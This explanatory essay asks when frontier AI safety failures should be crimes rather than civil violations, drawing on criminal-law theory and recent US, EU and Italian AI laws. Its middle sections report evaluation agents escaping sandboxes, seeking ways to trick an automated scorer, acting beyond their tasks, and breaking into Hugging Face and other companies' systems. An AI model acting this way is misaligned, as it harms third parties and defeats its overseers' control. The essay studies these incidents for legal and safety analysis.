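# When frontier AI development practices should be crimes rather than regulatory violations

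## How does a crime differ from a regulatory violation, and which do AI laws use?

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. In several jurisdictions, the companies that train them, called frontier developers, must now by law manage the risk that a model might contribute to mass deaths or escape human control. The European Union legislated first, in 2024, and California, New York and Illinois followed in 2025 and 2026. A company that breaches one of these duties commits a regulatory violation. It may have to obey an order or pay a civil penalty, which is money owed to the state without a criminal conviction.

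Bills and proposals from 2026 would make some unsafe practices crimes. Individuals could go to prison, and companies could be convicted or, at the extreme, forced to dissolve. Legal theorists call this criminalization, and they have debated since at least John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859) when a state may do it. Their arguments start from what a criminal case adds to a regulatory one.

### One skipped test, two kinds of case

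Suppose the law requires a frontier AI developer to follow its published safety plan, and the plan requires it to test every new model for its ability to help someone make a biological weapon. With a rival about to launch, the company's managers release a new model without running the test, and no attack follows.

Under a civil-penalty law such as California's, the state attorney general decides whether to sue and files the case much as a private plaintiff would. The court decides whether the state's account is more likely true than not, the usual standard of proof in American civil cases. The attorney general does not have to prove that anyone meant to skip the test, or even knew that it had not happened. Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15* makes a large developer liable if it "fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework", and the penalty depends on the severity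 of the violation. If the state wins, the company pays the penalty and its managers do not get a criminal record.

From the start of a criminal case over the same release, officials would have powers that no civil litigant has. According to *Theories of Criminal Law*, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's survey of Anglo-American scholarship, they may search, carry out surveillance, detain suspects for questioning and arrest them, with reasonable force if they resist. State officials also control the case throughout, so they can prosecute over the objections of the people wronged or drop a case that those people want to pursue. The AI laws already resemble criminal law in giving officials this control, since only public authorities can seek their penalties.

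Criminal defendants get stronger protection in return. They have the right to know the accusation, to speak to a lawyer in confidence and to stay silent, and the prosecution must prove its case beyond a reasonable doubt. The difference between the two standards of proof could decide a case about a skipped evaluation. If the company's servers held a file labelled as the evaluation's results, but most of its data seemed to come from an older model, a court might well think it more likely than not that nobody ran the test and still have a reasonable doubt.

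Some of these protections cover people but not companies. The US Supreme Court has held since *Hale v. Henkel* (1906) that a corporation cannot invoke the constitutional privilege against self-incrimination, so prosecutors can demand a developer's evaluation logs. An engineer or executive can still refuse to testify against themselves. This matters for any law that relies on self-reporting, including the AI laws that require developers to report safety incidents. In *United States v. Ward* (1980), an oil operator had reported his own spill, as federal law required, and the Coast Guard then imposed a $500 penalty on him. The Supreme Court rejected his claim that he had been forced to incriminate himself, because Congress had labelled the penalty civil and it was not punitive enough to override that label. Individuals facing criminal penalties for the same kind of conduct could rely on the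 self-incrimination objection that failed for Ward.

European courts give less weight to whether a penalty is labelled criminal or administrative. In *Menarini Diagnostics v. Italy* (2011), the European Court of Human Rights treated a €6 million competition fine as criminal under the right to a fair trial, although Italian law called it administrative. Very large regulatory fines on AI developers could therefore require some of the safeguards of a criminal trial, even though they don't lead to a conviction.

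A criminal conviction has consequences well beyond the sentence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions loss of the vote, exclusion from certain professions, refusal of entry to other countries and trouble finding insurance or housing. It also distinguishes punishment, which fails unless it leaves the offender worse off, from damages, which succeed when they repair the victim's loss, whatever happens to the defendant. A civil penalty fits neither description neatly, but its purpose looks much like that of a criminal fine, because it compensates nobody and legislators set it high enough to hurt.

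A civil penalty does not involve a conviction. The legal theorist A. P. Simester defends an account on which public condemnation happens at the guilty verdict, before any sentence. Saying that a court convicted someone already implies that their conduct reflects badly on them, which saying that a court held a company liable for a penalty does not, at least without the details. R. A. Duff, a philosopher of criminal law, emphasizes the trial, where the accused must answer in public for what they did. He thinks this has value even when the accused answers well and the court acquits. In a criminal trial, the managers who skipped the evaluation would have to explain why, and the company could not settle the matter just by paying. This contrast has limits, because a defendant in a civil trial also has to deny the claim or plead a defense, and Duff himself has explored how far civil proceedings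 call people to account.

### What the accused must have had in mind

*Mens rea* is the guilty state of mind that an offense requires. The American Law Institute's Model Penal Code (1962), on which many US states based their criminal codes, divides it into four levels.

Intention, which the Code calls purpose, is the most culpable mental state. People intend a result when bringing it about is one of their reasons for acting, so an employee who releases a model so that terrorists can use it intends the harm. Knowledge means awareness that a fact exists or that a result is practically certain to follow. Recklessness means consciously disregarding a substantial and unjustifiable risk. A head of research is reckless if she reads and understands a warning that the model may give real help to weapon-makers, but releases it anyway to beat a competitor. Negligence doesn't require awareness of the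 risk. She would be negligent if she never thought about the danger but a reasonable person in her job would have. For criminal negligence, the Code requires a gross deviation from reasonable care, which is more than a civil court requires to award damages.

The required state of mind can differ from one element of an offense to the next, which makes drafting difficult in practice. An executive may know that the required evaluation did not take place, be reckless about whether the model is dangerous, and not want anyone to die. She would be guilty of knowingly releasing a model without its required evaluation, but might well be innocent of knowingly endangering the public. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy finds the same issue in the English offense of causing death by dangerous driving, which requires that the driving fall below the standard of a qualified driver and kill someone.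 Theorists dispute whether the driver should also have to be aware that the driving was deficient.

Strict liability sits below negligence and requires neither a guilty state of mind nor carelessness. If a fault in the developer's scheduling software dropped the evaluation from the release checklist, the company would be liable even if everyone involved had taken every sensible precaution. California's penalty for breaching a safety framework is a strict liability rule on its face, since the section mentions no mental state. But the state's ban on false statements about catastrophic risk exempts statements that a developer made in good faith and that were reasonable in the circumstances, which puts the threshold close to negligence.

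New York's legislators lowered both the level of fault required for a violation and the maximum penalty while writing their own law. An early version of the bill from the New York State Senate prohibited false or misleading statements only if a developer made them "knowingly", and it allowed civil penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation. The law as amended drops "knowingly", adopts the exemption for reasonable statements made in good faith, and caps the penalty for a first violation at $1 million.

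Theorists have long disputed whether criminal liability should always require fault. Many hold that nobody should be criminally liable unless they are morally to blame, which normally means the offense must include some element of mens rea. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy questions whether this principle should apply to companies. Heavy fines for breaking health and safety rules need not ruin lives as prison does, and dropping the fault requirement makes it harder for violators to escape conviction. Convicting a company that isn't to blame may be tolerable if doing so protects enough people. This argument is weakest when the defendant is a person who could go to prison.

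### Crimes that resemble regulation

American courts accepted offenses of this type a century ago as public welfare offenses. In *United States v. Balint* (1922), the Supreme Court upheld an indictment for selling opium and coca derivatives without the required order form, even though it did not allege that the sellers knew what the drugs were. Similar offenses spread through the law on food, medicines, pollution and workplace safety, where one company's lapse can injure many people who cannot protect themselves. Frontier AI development fits that description fairly well.

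The Court later set some limits. Joseph Morissette collected spent bomb casings from an air force range, sold them as scrap and said he had thought they were abandoned. In *Morissette v. United States* (1952), the Court overturned his conviction for taking government property because the trial judge had refused to let the jury consider that belief. Justice Robert Jackson contrasted theft with public welfare offenses, which usually carry small penalties and do no grave damage to an offender's reputation. *Staples v. United States* (1994) concerned possession of an unregistered machine gun, which carried up to ten years in prison. The Court required proof that the owner knew his rifle had the features that made it a machine gun, partly because the penalty was severe.

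These are rules for interpreting statutes, and a legislature can override them by writing clearly. Otherwise, anyone drafting an AI offense faces a trade-off between a heavy penalty and ease of proof. If the statute doesn't specify a state of mind, a court may accept strict liability when the penalty is a modest fine, but it will probably require proof of knowledge or something like it when the penalty is years in prison.

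The border between crime and regulation is even harder to find in English law, because Parliament has made so many regulatory breaches formally criminal. Under the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974, an employer commits an offense if it fails to protect workers, or members of the public whom its work exposes to risk, so far as is reasonably practicable. The offense doesn't require that anyone be hurt, and once the prosecution has shown the risk, the employer must prove that it could not reasonably have done more. Under the Companies Act 2006, when a company files its accounts late, the company owes a civil penalty and its directors commit a crime. British drafters who followed these habits could make skipping an AI evaluation a criminal offense without meaning to treat it as very serious, while drafters in California attach a civil penalty to the same conduct.

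So the formal label does little to distinguish crimes from regulatory violations. The serious arguments about frontier AI concern crimes in a fuller sense, which require fault, carry public condemnation and can lead to prison.

### Four tests, and how firmly they bind

Four requirements run through the theory of when a legislature may create such crimes.

A criminal law must prevent harm, or a serious risk of harm, to others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes two versions of this requirement: the conduct itself must be harmful or unreasonably risky, or making it a crime must prevent harm without imposing disproportionate burdens. A ban on releasing unevaluated models could prevent harm overall even if most of those models would have been safe.

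Only morally wrongful conduct may be made a crime. Breaking a rule that exists only because a legislature made it can still be wrongful. For example, traffic rules help drivers meet a duty not to endanger others, and that duty would exist without legislation.

The state should use criminal law only as a last resort, where less severe means would not be enough. For frontier AI, the main alternatives are civil fines, damages and licensing, which requires an authority's approval before an activity begins.

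**Enforceability.** Officials must be able to detect the offense, prove it and enforce the law fairly at an acceptable cost. Criminalizing conduct that nobody can detect may drive it underground, and prosecuting a crime only occasionally invites suspicion about how prosecutors choose their targets.

Theorists disagree about whether such tests are fixed constraints. On the strict view, a proposed crime that fails the wrongfulness test is impermissible however much harm it would prevent. Simester and his co-author Andreas von Hirsch argue that convicting people censures them for acting wrongly, so it defames them if they did not. The philosopher Douglas Husak reaches the same conclusion by considering punishment, which deliberately harms people and exposes them to stigma. He argues that everyone has a right against such treatment, and that only a person's own wrongdoing can justify infringing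 it.

Victor Tadros, another philosopher of criminal law, thinks these arguments claim too much. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains his case with an example. Suppose a ban on gun possession would save many lives, and one man keeps a gun safely on his wall because he likes how it looks. He endangers nobody, but he could easily do without the gun. If the state exempted safe owners, more people would keep guns in the mistaken belief that they were safe too, and some of those mistakes would be fatal. Tadros concludes that the state may sometimes punish even the safe owner, and that legislators have to weigh everything that matters about a proposed crime instead of checking it against a rule set in advance.

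A developer that skips the evaluation of a harmless model is in roughly the same position as the gun owner. Its managers may be right to feel sure of the model, but a law that excused confident developers would also excuse those who were mistaken. If anything, the developer has less reason to complain, because the gun owner can see that his gun is safe, while the point of the evaluation was to find out whether the model is.

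A more modest defense of constraints on criminalization is that legislators make mistakes. A speed limit forbids some safe driving, but it is worth having because it prevents worse misjudgments by drivers. Similarly, a firm rule against creating crimes without evidence that they are necessary and proportionate would block a few good laws and might stop many bad ones. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats this argument as unfinished because it depends on how many errors legislators would make without the rule and how many good laws the rule would block. Nobody has good figures for either.

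The dispute matters more for frontier AI than for most subjects. If legislators may weigh considerations against each other, even a small chance of thousands of deaths can outweigh real doubts about wrongfulness or enforceability. This makes weighing attractive, but it is also a reason to distrust it here, because a large enough potential disaster would justify almost any prohibition.

### What the AI laws provide

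The American Enterprise Institute's October 2026 review, *Regulating the Frontier*, covers the frontier AI laws enacted by California, New York and Illinois. At the start of December 2026, only California's is in force. The three laws share most of their definitions. A frontier model is a broadly capable model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. A large frontier developer is one whose revenue, including that of its affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous year. Catastrophic risk means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime such as murder or theft without meaningful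 human oversight, or escaping control.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) requires a large developer to write, publish and comply with a framework that describes how it sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, assesses its models against them, applies safeguards, and manages risks from using models inside the company. The developer must also publish summaries of its risk assessments and their results when it releases a model, but the law does not prescribe any particular evaluation. A developer that skips an evaluation therefore breaks the law if its own framework called for that evaluation or if it claims to have run it. The developer can also change its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. As it stands, SB 53 is a poor basis for a criminal offense, because two companies could do the same thing and only the one with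 the more cautious framework would be guilty.

California also expects its definitions to change. Another section of the law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend each year whether to update the definitions of "frontier model" and "frontier developer". Regulators can work with changing definitions, but criminal law has more difficulty with them because it has to give people fair warning of what could send them to prison.

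New York's law changed more sharply. An early version prohibited developers from deploying a model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, defined as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage, though violations carried only a civil penalty. The governor signed the law on December 19, 2025 and a negotiated amendment on March 27, 2026 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). The current text, in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, has no such prohibition and follows California's model of frameworks and disclosure. The amendment also cut the maximum penalties from $10 million and $30 million to $1 million and $3 million, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

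Illinois has gone furthest of the three on testing. Its *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), signed on July 6, 2026, is the first state law to require independent safety audits, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The act requires a large developer to hire an outside auditor every year from 2028 to check whether it has complied with its framework, which makes a skipped evaluation more likely to be discovered. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and payment may not depend on the result. A developer that fails to commission the audit faces the same penalty as one that ignores its framework. Drafts of both the California and New York bills contained third-party requirements that legislators later removed, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI rules by the think tank CSIS.

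All three acts require every frontier developer to report critical safety incidents and avoid false statements about catastrophic risk. But their main penalty clauses, which set penalties of $1 million and more, apply only to large developers. A smaller company that hid an incident would breach its duty without facing those penalties.

The EU AI Act covers more companies and allows far larger fines. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk once training has used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. Article 55 requires providers of such models to evaluate them, including through adversarial testing, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses. A provider that skips this evaluation breaches the Act itself, regardless of what its own safety plan promised. Article 101 lets the European Commission fine providers that infringe the rules "intentionally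 or negligently", so the Commission must find fault before it can impose a regulatory fine. The American penalty clauses, on their face, mostly do not require a finding of fault.

| Law | Applies from | Deadline for reporting a serious incident | Maximum penalty | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | January 1, 2026 | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | $1 million per violation | Attorney general, in civil court |
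| New York RAISE Act, as amended | January 1, 2027 | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one; $1,000 a day for failing to file a disclosure statement | Attorney general, in civil court; Department of Financial Services for the daily penalty |
| Illinois SB 315 | January 1, 2027; framework and audit duties from January 1, 2028 | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Same amounts as New York | Attorney general, in civil court; state emergency management agency for the daily penalty |
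| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Duties from August 2, 2025; fines from August 2, 2026 | Without undue delay | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | European Commission |

For a developer with $10 billion in annual revenue, the maximum European fine is about $300 million. A first violation in New York would cost the same company at most $1 million, or 0.01% of its revenue.

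None of the four laws attaches a criminal penalty to a safety duty. A developer's staff could still commit a crime while violating one of them, for instance by lying to officials, but the offense would fall under general criminal law. Bills from 2026 such as the FRONTIER Act would go further. California may also tighten its own rules. Mowshowitz (2026), in *RTFB*, welcomes AB 1, a state bill from December 2026, as bringing SB 53 closer to what it should have been.

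Italy has come closest to making AI safety a duty under criminal law. The business newspaper Il Sole 24 Ore describes a draft decree that would add an Article 437-bis to the criminal code, punishing anyone who fails to adopt safety measures in AI systems, whether intentionally or through gross negligence. Both companies and individuals could be liable. Decode39, an Italian policy news site, reports that the offense covers high-risk systems, includes failing to provide adequate human oversight, and would add to the EU rules through national law. The omission must also create a danger. noze's *AI*, a briefing on an Italian company's website, gives prison terms of one to five years, or two to eight where the danger concerns public safety or state security, based on early reconstructions of the draft. The offense would not reach every frontier developer, because "high-risk" in EU law refers mainly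 to uses such as medical devices, hiring and critical infrastructure, not to a model's general capability. In the case of the skipped evaluation, an Italian prosecutor would have to show that the model formed part of a high-risk system, that the omission put people in concrete danger, and that someone was at least grossly negligent. California's attorney general could collect a penalty without proving any of these.

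## Can creating a risk be a crime if nobody has been hurt?

Under Italy's draft, a prosecutor would have to prove danger but not injury. Using criminal law against AI catastrophes requires offenses of this kind, because a prosecution that starts after thousands of people have died is too late to save them. Whether such offenses pass the harm test depends on which version of the test one accepts.

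### Several harm principles

In *On Liberty*, Mill argued that a state may coerce people only to prevent harm to others. Joel Feinberg, an American philosopher who applied this idea to criminal law in detail, proposed a weaker version in 1984. *The Limits of Law*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, quotes him as saying that there is always a good reason for a criminal law if it would effectively prevent harm to people other than the offender and probably no other means would work as well without a greater sacrifice of other values. Unlike Mill's principle, which rules out laws that coerce people for any other purpose, Feinberg's only gives a reason in favor of some laws, which other reasons can outweigh.

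The legal philosopher James Edwards, in *Harm Principles* (2014), shows that many different principles are called "the harm principle". Some require every criminal law to prevent harm, while others make preventing harm one consideration among several. He rejects as implausible any version in which harm alone is enough to permit a ban. For example, a new restaurant can ruin the one next door, but hardly anyone thinks opening it should be a crime.

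*'Remote Harms' and the Two Harm Principles* (Duff and Marshall, 2014) calls the version of the harm test about conduct the Harmful Conduct Principle, and the version about the effect of a ban the Harm Prevention Principle. The two permit different laws. A developer that keeps quiet about a near miss may not endanger anyone by doing so, so the conduct principle gives little support to punishing it. The prevention principle could support punishment if reports let other developers fix the same weakness. For drug use, the prevention principle may support a ban less than the conduct principle does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a ban can hand production to criminal gangs and keep users away from doctors, so it may do more harm than it prevents even though the drug is dangerous.

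Supporters of an AI offense should be clear about which principle they rely on, even though Duff and Marshall (2015) don't ask legislators to choose between the two. Supporters who rely on the conduct principle need evidence that the practice is dangerous, while those who rely on the prevention principle need evidence that a ban would work.

Both principles rely heavily on the word "risk". Feinberg thought that people suffer harm when something sets back their interests, and other theorists require the loss of valuable abilities or opportunities. On either view, someone exposed to a danger that passes usually hasn't been harmed. If endangering people may be made a crime, it must be because of the harm that could have followed.

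### Three ways to punish a drunk driver

For decades, criminal law has punished some dangerous driving even when nobody is hurt. A drunk driver who kills a pedestrian commits a crime of causing harm, such as vehicular homicide. If he speeds through a busy crossing without hitting anyone, he may be guilty of reckless endangerment, which the Model Penal Code defines as recklessly doing something that "places or may place" another person in danger of death or serious injury. If he drives home slowly on empty roads, he is still guilty of drunk driving in most US states if his blood alcohol is 0.08% or higher.

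Theorists call the offense at the crossing concrete endangerment, because the prosecution must prove that the conduct was dangerous on that occasion. Driving over the blood alcohol limit is abstract endangerment. The law bans it because it is dangerous in general, so a driver is guilty even if the road was empty. Breach of a limit is easier to prove than actual danger, and a limit doesn't rely on drunk people to judge how well they drive. The drawback is that courts convict some people who endangered nobody.

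Abstract endangerment offenses are common in dangerous industries too. Under US federal law, storing explosives in breach of regulations is a crime punishable by up to a year in prison, even if nothing explodes or is stolen.

A frontier AI law could use any of the three forms. It could punish a developer whose model helped someone kill, a developer that released a model capable of giving such help, or a developer that released a model without testing for that capability. Italy's draft requires concrete danger, which would be hard to prove for a frontier model. Prosecutors would have to prove what the model could do and that somebody was in a position to use it. If the developer never tested the model, there may be no evidence of what it could do. An abstract offense would not require this proof, but it would also apply to developers whose models were harmless.

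### The break-in at Hugging Face

Frontier models have already caused harm outside the companies that built them. In July 2026, OpenAI was using a cybersecurity evaluation called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could find and exploit weaknesses in software. It had switched off some safeguards so that the results would reflect the models' full abilities. The models ran as agents, which carry out long tasks without step-by-step human direction. Each worked in a sandbox, a computing environment meant to be sealed off from the internet and from other agents. The agents installed software from Artifactory, a package store that OpenAI hosted internally.

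OpenAI's August technical report describes two months of warnings. On May 12 an agent left a note in Artifactory asking other agents for a file. By May 26 agents were exploiting a flaw in Artifactory to reach the internet, and around that time an internal team noticed. On June 27 a monitoring tool raised an alarm, which staff traced to an ExploitGym run, but on-call responders advised that stopping it was unnecessary. Heavy agent activity crashed Artifactory on July 4. Responders discovered that agents had gained administrator rights, took the system offline and blocked the weaknesses they knew about. The cybersecurity evaluations resumed on July 7.

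Agents regained internet access the next day, and on July 9 one of them got past OpenAI's network controls through a previously unknown weakness. On July 10 an agent found 14 exposed user credentials in a public dataset. They were for Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Agents then uploaded malicious datasets that let them run commands on Hugging Face's production systems. The intrusion lasted until July 13. Hugging Face announced it on July 16 without knowing who was behind it, and OpenAI linked it to its agents four days later.

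OpenAI also let outside investigators from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, work on its premises for six days. They reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. Many had impossible tasks and were looking for information that would help them trick the automated scorer, although OpenAI's version of the scorer did not include the check they were trying to beat. They recognized that the attack was outside the scope of their tasks and went ahead anyway.

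The investigators relied on AI tools to read most of the roughly 1,300 very long transcripts, and their agreement with OpenAI excluded the extent of the security compromise from their investigation. The account of the damage therefore comes mainly from the two companies.

On that account, some harm occurred. The agents ran code on 41 of the workers that process Hugging Face's datasets, took production credentials, downloaded four private code repositories and copied private test material from a user's account. The only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets that seem to relate to the tests, according to a Hugging Face timeline quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026). The company had to rebuild machines, replace credentials and bring in forensic specialists, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). All of this sets back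 interests in Feinberg's sense, even where the owners still have their files.

The agents also risked harms that did not occur. They altered a private Hugging Face repository and drafted a request to merge a change, but no release followed. Inside OpenAI, they replaced a trusted software image with one they controlled, though the company found no evidence that anything ran it. Hugging Face found no tampering with its public models or packages, which many other organizations download and use. Agents with the same administrator-level access to some of Hugging Face's systems but a different goal might have tried to alter those models or packages. The investigators did not study whether these agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. Nobody was physically hurt, and no known loss comes near the $1 billion that state laws use to define a catastrophe.

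Bruce Schneier, a security expert, asked why OpenAI was not facing charges under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US hacking statute. He compared the case to the Morris worm, an experimental program that spread across the early internet in 1988. An appeals court upheld its creator's conviction in 1991, holding that prosecutors had to prove he meant to access computers without authorization but not that he meant to damage them. Even that lower requirement would be hard to meet in OpenAI's case, whether or not a company is legally responsible for what its AI agents do. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face's chief executive said he strongly believed there was "no malicious intent". Nothing public suggests that anyone at OpenAI wanted the break-in. An endangerment offense could instead cover running dangerous tests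 in a sandbox that the developer had reason to think was leaking.

The disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organizations. A contractor, Irregular, had provided test environments that were open to the internet because of a misunderstanding between the two companies. In one case, a model obtained credentials and access to several hundred rows of a company's data. In another, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems within about an hour. The two victims Anthropic had reached by the time of the report had not noticed the break-ins.

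Anthropic first described these cases as closer to an operational failure than a model failure. In a later assessment, it withdrew its strong claims about what the models had believed, called some of their behavior reckless, and added a fourth incident from January 2026. It also reported that a model had deleted records in one of the first three incidents.

Meta had a similar case. Its model Muse Spark 1.1 exploited a weakness in another company's systems and changed them, according to a source in Mann's *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing*. A spokesperson quoted in Willison's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026) blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular for giving the model internet access. The Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) published a letter to Meta questioning how it authorizes tests with reduced safeguards.

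### When can a distant harm be charged to the developer?

In *Extending the Harm Principle* (1996), Andreas von Hirsch proposed a method for deciding whether to ban conduct whose harm is remote, either because it may never happen or because it depends on what someone else does. A legislator first weighs how grave the harm would be and how likely it is. The graver the harm, the less likely it needs to be to justify a ban. The legislator then weighs this against the value of the conduct and the burden a ban would place on people's freedom. If the case for a ban survives, the legislator asks whether it is fair to hold this person responsible for that harm, which von Hirsch calls fair imputation.

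The July incidents show why the value of an activity and the burden of a precaution both matter. Developers use cybersecurity evaluations to decide which safeguards a model needs, so a ban on risky evaluations would deprive them of that information and could leave the public less safe. Requiring developers to seal the sandbox would be much less burdensome. Anthropic acknowledged that checking every route to the internet before testing would have helped reveal the problem sooner. The incidents therefore support criminalizing testing without containment far more than criminalizing tests of dangerous abilities.

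Fair imputation matters most when the harm passes through another person's free choice. The "broken windows" theory of policing, for example, holds that tolerating beggars signals to criminals that nobody is watching the area. Even if that is true, the legal scholar Dennis Baker objects in *The Moral Limits of Criminalizing Remote Harms* (2007) to punishing beggars merely for influencing what burglars choose to do. Similarly, if selling something that a customer might misuse were enough for guilt, shopkeepers' liberty would depend on their customers' decisions.

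Von Hirsch and Simester look for a closer connection, in which the first person's conduct somehow endorses or underwrites the later choice. Suppose a user gets a model to help make a biological weapon. A developer that tested the model, found no serious ability to help with such weapons and installed reasonable safeguards is in the shopkeeper's position. A developer has a closer connection to the attack if it saw test results showing expert-level help and released the model without safeguards, because it knowingly supplied the help that the attacker lacked.

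A developer that runs its model as an online service also has more control than a shopkeeper, because it can refuse requests and close accounts after the sale. A developer that publishes the model's weights, the numbers that let anyone run a copy, gives up most of that control. It is fair to hold the developer responsible for giving up control, but harder to justify holding it responsible for everything people later do with their copies.

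Harm is easier to impute to the developer when a model acts on its own than when a criminal misuses it, because no criminal stands between the developer and the victim. The law does not treat a model as a person who can take the blame, and OpenAI chose the task, the safeguards and the sandbox. In the Anthropic and Meta incidents, a second company was also involved, but it made a mistake rather than choosing to commit a crime. A developer that hires a contractor to contain a dangerous test can reasonably be expected to check the containment. For autonomous models, the likelihood of harm is a harder problem than imputation.

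### A 1 in 10,000 chance of 100,000 deaths

The figures here are illustrative, apart from those attributed to Anthropic. Suppose that releasing a certain model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing 100,000 people and otherwise kills nobody. The expected toll is the probability multiplied by the number of deaths:

1/10,000 × 100,000 = 10 deaths

In 9,999 cases out of 10,000, though, nobody dies, so a prosecutor enforcing a ban would nearly always charge someone whose release did no harm. The case for a ban looks stronger across many releases. If developers made 100 such releases a year and the risks were independent, the chance of at least one disaster would be about 1% in a year and almost 10% over a decade.

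Suppose another equally qualified expert thinks the chance is a thousand times lower, at 1 in 10 million. The expected toll falls to 0.01 deaths per release, or an average of one death for every hundred releases. If each release would also save one life on average, perhaps by speeding up medical research, the higher estimate favors a ban and the lower one favors the release.

Averaging the two estimates does not resolve the disagreement between them. The ordinary average of the probabilities gives about 5 expected deaths. The geometric average, which is the square root of their product and gives equal weight to equal ratios, gives about 0.3. A legislator's choice of average would therefore determine whether the release appears to kill more people than it saves.

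Anthropic's figures show how such gaps can arise. In its first review, the company found unauthorized access in 6 of 141,006 evaluation runs, or about 1 in 23,500. When it later simulated a misconfigured test that could only be solved by going out of bounds, Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action roughly 80% of the time. The figures don't conflict, because they cover different models and conditions. But someone estimating the danger of the next evaluation could start from either rate, and the second is nearly 19,000 times the first.

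A legislature can avoid some of the dispute by working out how likely a disaster would have to be for a rule to be worth its cost. If it values each life at $10 million, a round figure somewhat below what US regulators have recently used, 100,000 deaths amount to a loss of $1 trillion. Banning the release at a sacrifice of $1 billion in benefits is then worthwhile only if the chance of disaster exceeds 1 in 1,000. If the law instead requires a test that costs $10 million, including the delay, and has a 50% chance of revealing the danger in time to prevent the disaster, the rule is worthwhile whenever the chance of disaster exceeds 1 in 50,000.

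At a probability of 1 in 10,000, requiring the test is worthwhile but imposing the ban is not. At 1 in 10 million, neither is worthwhile, so the calculation narrows the disagreement but does not end it. The calculation also omits the harm that punishment does, including to people who are wrongly convicted. Counting that harm raises the probability needed to justify making the conduct a crime.

The wording of the offense determines who has to resolve the dispute. If the crime were "creating an unreasonable risk of catastrophe", a jury would have to decide between the experts, and it would easily find reasonable doubt in a thousandfold disagreement. If the crime were releasing a model without a required test, the legislature would have judged the risk in advance, as it does with drunk-driving limits, and the prosecution would only have to prove that the developer released the model without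 the test.

Drunk-driving laws also rest on much better evidence. In a study in Grand Rapids, Michigan, published in 1964, researchers compared the blood alcohol of thousands of drivers who had crashed with that of thousands who had not. Nobody can do the same for AI catastrophes, because none has happened. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls the break-in a "warning shot", and Ajeya Cotra, one of the outside investigators, wrote on Planned Obsolescence that it might be the last. The incident is good evidence that containment can fail and that staff can miss the signs, but it gives little indication of how often such a failure would lead to mass death.

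Criminal law doesn't require a precise probability of harm, and legislatures have long banned dangerous conduct without agreement on how likely the harm was. But the less certain the risk, the less a ban should demand of people whose conduct may turn out to be harmless. When risk estimates are disputed, it is much easier to justify criminal penalties for skipping a fairly cheap test than for releasing a model at all.

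### Does a harm principle stretched to risk exclude anything?

*The Collapse of the Harm Principle* (Harcourt, 1999) argued that the harm principle no longer worked. Campaigners against pornography, prostitution and drug use had once relied on morality, but they had learned to argue from harm. The broken windows theory even connected begging to violent crime. The principle only tests whether there is some harm, so it cannot settle a dispute in which both sides can point to one.

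The objection is more serious when risk counts as well as harm. Publishing a training technique, selling computer chips or teaching a course on machine learning might each make a catastrophe slightly more likely. If the catastrophe is large enough, even a tiny probability gives a high expected toll. A 1 in 100 million chance of killing all 8 billion people has an expected toll of 80 deaths, eight times that of the release in the example, and hardly anyone could show that such a small estimate was wrong.

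The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that a principle doesn't constrain people who only claim to follow it. To follow the Harm Prevention Principle, politicians need adequate evidence that a law is necessary and proportionate. On this reading, Harcourt has shown that politicians misuse the principle, not that it would be empty if they followed it.

The reply is convincing for begging, since researchers can compare crime in places that punish beggars with crime in places that don't. It is less convincing for extinction, because researchers can't make that comparison and anyone can imagine a disaster large enough to support their argument. For extinction, the principle constrains legislators only if they insist on evidence of how the harm would happen. Developers' own records now provide some of that evidence for tests run in badly sealed sandboxes, where models reached real systems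 and stole from them. No comparable record connects a machine learning course to a disaster. Fair imputation also protects the teacher, whatever the probability of disaster, because teaching a subject does not endorse whatever a student later decides to build.

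## Is careless frontier development wrong enough to condemn?

Dangerous conduct is not always wrong. A surgeon who attempts a risky operation on a dying patient may shorten the patient's life, but convicting her would condemn someone who acted well. The wrongfulness test excludes cases like hers by limiting crimes to morally wrong conduct. A frontier AI practice can therefore be dangerous enough to pass the harm test and still fail this one.

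### A condition for punishment, or a reason for it

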